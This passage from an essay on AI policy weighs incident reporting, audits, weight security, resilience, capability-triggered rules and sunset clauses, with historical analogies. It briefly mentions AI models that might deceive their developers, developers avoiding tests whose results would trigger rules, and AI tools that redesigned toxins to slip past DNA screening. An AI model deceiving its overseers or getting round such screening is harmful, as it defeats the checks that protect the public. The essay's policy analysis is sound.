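| Transparency and incident reporting | Early warning, if officials can act within days | Years of data for writing better rules | A record of ordinary harms, at modest cost |
| Independent audits | Some failures caught, though tests may be out of date | Auditors improve with practice | Mostly a cost |
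| Technical staff in government | Vital, but only if already hired | Expertise grows with the industry | Better decisions when the state buys software |
| Security of model weights | Fewer groups with dangerous models | A lead preserved for some months | Trade secrets protected |
| Resilience against misuse | Smaller losses, but perhaps too late for the worst attacks | Defences spread before most attackers adapt | Protection from ordinary crime and disease |
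| Rules that tighten when a capability is shown | Strong protection, if the trigger works | Gradual tightening | Almost no cost |

None of the six choices does serious harm in any column. They differ much more in how easily they fail. There is little evidence about this from AI, and the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Reporting

In August 1998, American regulators approved a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies. By the following July, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and later studies estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000. Officials could act on so few reports because epidemiologists knew how common the condition normally was and could investigate quickly.

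Reporting seems to achieve less when officials have no such means of following up. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. That is a real but small benefit from a cheap rule. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that monitoring is often thought ineffective unless rewards or penalties back it up.

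It also matters a great deal whether near misses count as incidents. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but their company had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began collecting reports of near misses from the whole industry. Nobody knows how many crashes this has prevented, but a warning shared between airlines could have prevented the one in 1974.

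AI laws are weak on the reporting of near misses. California's SB 53 targets risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to METR's comparison of American and European rules (2026). The attack on Hugging Face was closer to a near miss. According to LawAI, a research institute, state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and they require very little information even when they apply.

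OpenAI did report the attack to the European Union's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the European duty too. It warns that other incidents could go unreported, and points to a May incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light later. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Legislators therefore have almost no evidence of which design works best. They could still fix the most obvious gap by writing the broader definition from October's voluntary federal practices into law.

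### Audits and expertise

Some of the best evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

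The experiment supports the suggestion from Newsom's advisers that the state should assign AI auditors, but it gives less reason for confidence in what those auditors would do. A pollution auditor can compare the particles in a chimney with a legal limit, whereas an AI auditor has no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, and a test that works on one model may not work on the next. Audits are therefore less robust than reporting, because someone has to know in advance what to look for.

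A second experiment in Gujarat shows the value of expertise. Inspectors visited a random group of factories more than twice as often as the others, but those factories barely reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections officials chose for themselves, using what they knew about local factories, cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. A government that doubled its AI inspectors without hiring people who understood the technology might also gain little.

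AI specialists are hard to find quickly. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how governments should prepare for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern such AI, and so must start before it exists. This is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They recommend starting at once with whatever governments can do fastest. One option is to borrow specialists from universities. An agency can also lose its experts much faster than it hired them, as the trouble at the American AI testing centre suggests.

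### Security and resilience

Protecting model weights from theft is valuable in every future, but developers would do much of it anyway to safeguard their investment. A government adds most by requiring defences against foreign intelligence services, because those defences may be worth more to the country than to the company that pays for them.

Preventing the theft of an AI model mostly delays the would-be thief. Historians commonly estimate that Klaus Fuchs and other spies saved Soviet scientists one to two years in building an atomic bomb. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, stealing the best American model would save them about that long. That could matter enormously if a decisive moment falls within those months, or if the thief is a criminal group that could never have trained the model itself. Otherwise the effect would probably fade as the thieves' rivals moved on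 to better models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to rely on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. If many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as a single worm could infect huge numbers of Windows computers in the 2000s. These are good objections to making secrecy the only defence, but they don't count against securing weights that a developer has chosen not to publish.

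"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. According to the paper, three kinds of measure should help whatever happens to AI: protecting democratic institutions such as a free press, building expertise and transparency, and creating direct defences, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The paper also suggests promoting competition, partly through openly released models, and having several regulators instead of one. It acknowledges that these last measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

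That advice doesn't work for published weights, because nobody can take them back. The other measures look much safer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects its premise and argues that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first need not resemble earlier ones. Yet it accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, though for the opposite reason. It argues that defenders must not fall behind attackers because AI is not normal. When people with opposed views of AI support some of the same measures, that is at least rough evidence that those measures would hold up across different futures.

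Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences, and a 2025 study led by Microsoft shows that such defences can keep up with AI, at least for a while. The study found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then updated it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening also protects against terrorists who don't use AI, so it would be worth having even if AI progress stalled.

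But 97% is less reassuring if a single success would be a disaster. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). An attacker would still have to make and spread the toxin, which is difficult. Resilience works best against harms such as fraud, where stopping most attempts prevents most of the damage. It is a poor substitute for prevention when one failure could kill millions of people.

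### Rules that tighten

A conditional rule imposes little burden until a test shows that AI has some dangerous capability, and then it imposes stricter duties. Suppose the legislature in the original regret table passes the reporting law with a clause that activates the strict statute if progress turns out to be fast. If the clause always worked, the package would yield 10, 5 and 2, and its largest regret would be 1. If the clause worked only half the time, the package would yield 8, 5 and 2, and its largest regret would be 2. That is still lower than the largest regret of any of the three original options, provided the clause doesn't also activate by mistake.

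Choosing the trigger for a policy is hard. Sarma and colleagues think security rules should depend on what a model can do, not on how many people use it, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, though the agencies that provide it must be ready beforehand. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or does more than half of AI research.

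Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss some of the danger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. She said barriers to release would lengthen the time when outsiders have no access to the models. Test results during development should therefore trigger the rules. But companies run most of those tests, and they have a reason not to look for high scores if they know those scores will bring stricter rules.

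Politicians can also cancel a trigger when it begins to hurt. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, if spending grew too fast. From 2003 it overrode the cuts 17 times, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would instead use such milestones to guide regular reassessment.

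The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows that governments can successfully tighten a rule over time. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. The treaty required regular scientific reviews and let members speed up the cuts without ratifying a new agreement. By 1992 they had decided that rich countries should end production almost completely by 1996. Industry had found substitutes by then, which made the decision much easier than the Medicare cuts. A developer barred from using its best AI model may have no comparable substitute.

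A rule that loosens when compliance becomes expensive can loosen when it is most needed. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend a Safety Valve for climate policy, which relaxes emission limits if cuts become too expensive. But in the worst future that a computer search found for this policy, cutting pollution was very expensive and people were also unusually vulnerable to it. The limits were relaxed, pollution grew, and epidemics killed a large part of the population of the poorer countries. An AI rule that relaxed whenever safety work became expensive would have the same flaw, because the most dangerous models may be the hardest to make safe.

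Conditional rules may appeal to people who distrust drastic measures. Stephen Downes, a critic, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent case against "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts people because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, limits the liberty of people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal government. If an ordinary legislature sets the trigger for stricter rules, the process doesn't bypass normal government, and the objection about undemonstrated harms is weaker. But Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can leave a hard choice to someone else. A legislature can show that it is serious by writing the stricter rules now and funding the people who will enforce them.

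### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires somebody to reconsider the law, which stays in force if nobody acts. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies last because people stop paying attention to them, this difference matters a lot, because a neglected law will stay in force if it has a review clause but expire if it has a sunset clause.

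A sunset clause sometimes ends a law that most politicians want to keep. In 2015 Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks. The law had support in both parties, but it expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress failed to pass a spending bill that would have extended it. Congress revived it six weeks later. Sunset clauses can also fail to remove anything. Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and the following March Congress made 14 of them permanent.

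An example shows when a sunset clause is worth the risk. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it does *V* units of good after its renewal date, and a 30% chance of being bad, in which case it does *H* units of harm. Without a sunset clause it stays in force either way. With one, legislators renew a good rule 90% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. The expected values are

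$$\text{no sunset} = 0.7V - 0.3H$$

$$\text{sunset} = 0.63V - 0.12H$$

A sunset clause is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 39% of *V*. A reporting rule probably should not expire, because a badly designed one mostly creates needless paperwork. A sunset clause makes sense for emergency powers or a licensing system that could entrench today's leading companies, because *H* could easily exceed *V*.

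All this assumes that legislators can tell a good rule from a bad one by the renewal date. If they renew both equally often, the clause only reduces the value of any rule worth passing. The renewal vote may also come at a bad time. A five-year clause in a law passed this winter would expire around the end of 2031, close to many of the central forecasts for AGI. If Callander is right that an industry's political strength grows faster than legislators learn, the law's supporters might then lose a vote they could win today.

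A legislature can avoid some of this by scheduling some parts of a law to be revised more often than others. The duty to report incidents could be permanent, while the definition of an incident and the compute threshold could come up for revision every two years. Schiff notes that the EU's AI Act already has provisions for updating its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, though he expects major changes to be harder now that the act is law. If officials miss a deadline, the old definition should stay in force until they agree on a new one, so that companies always have to report incidents.
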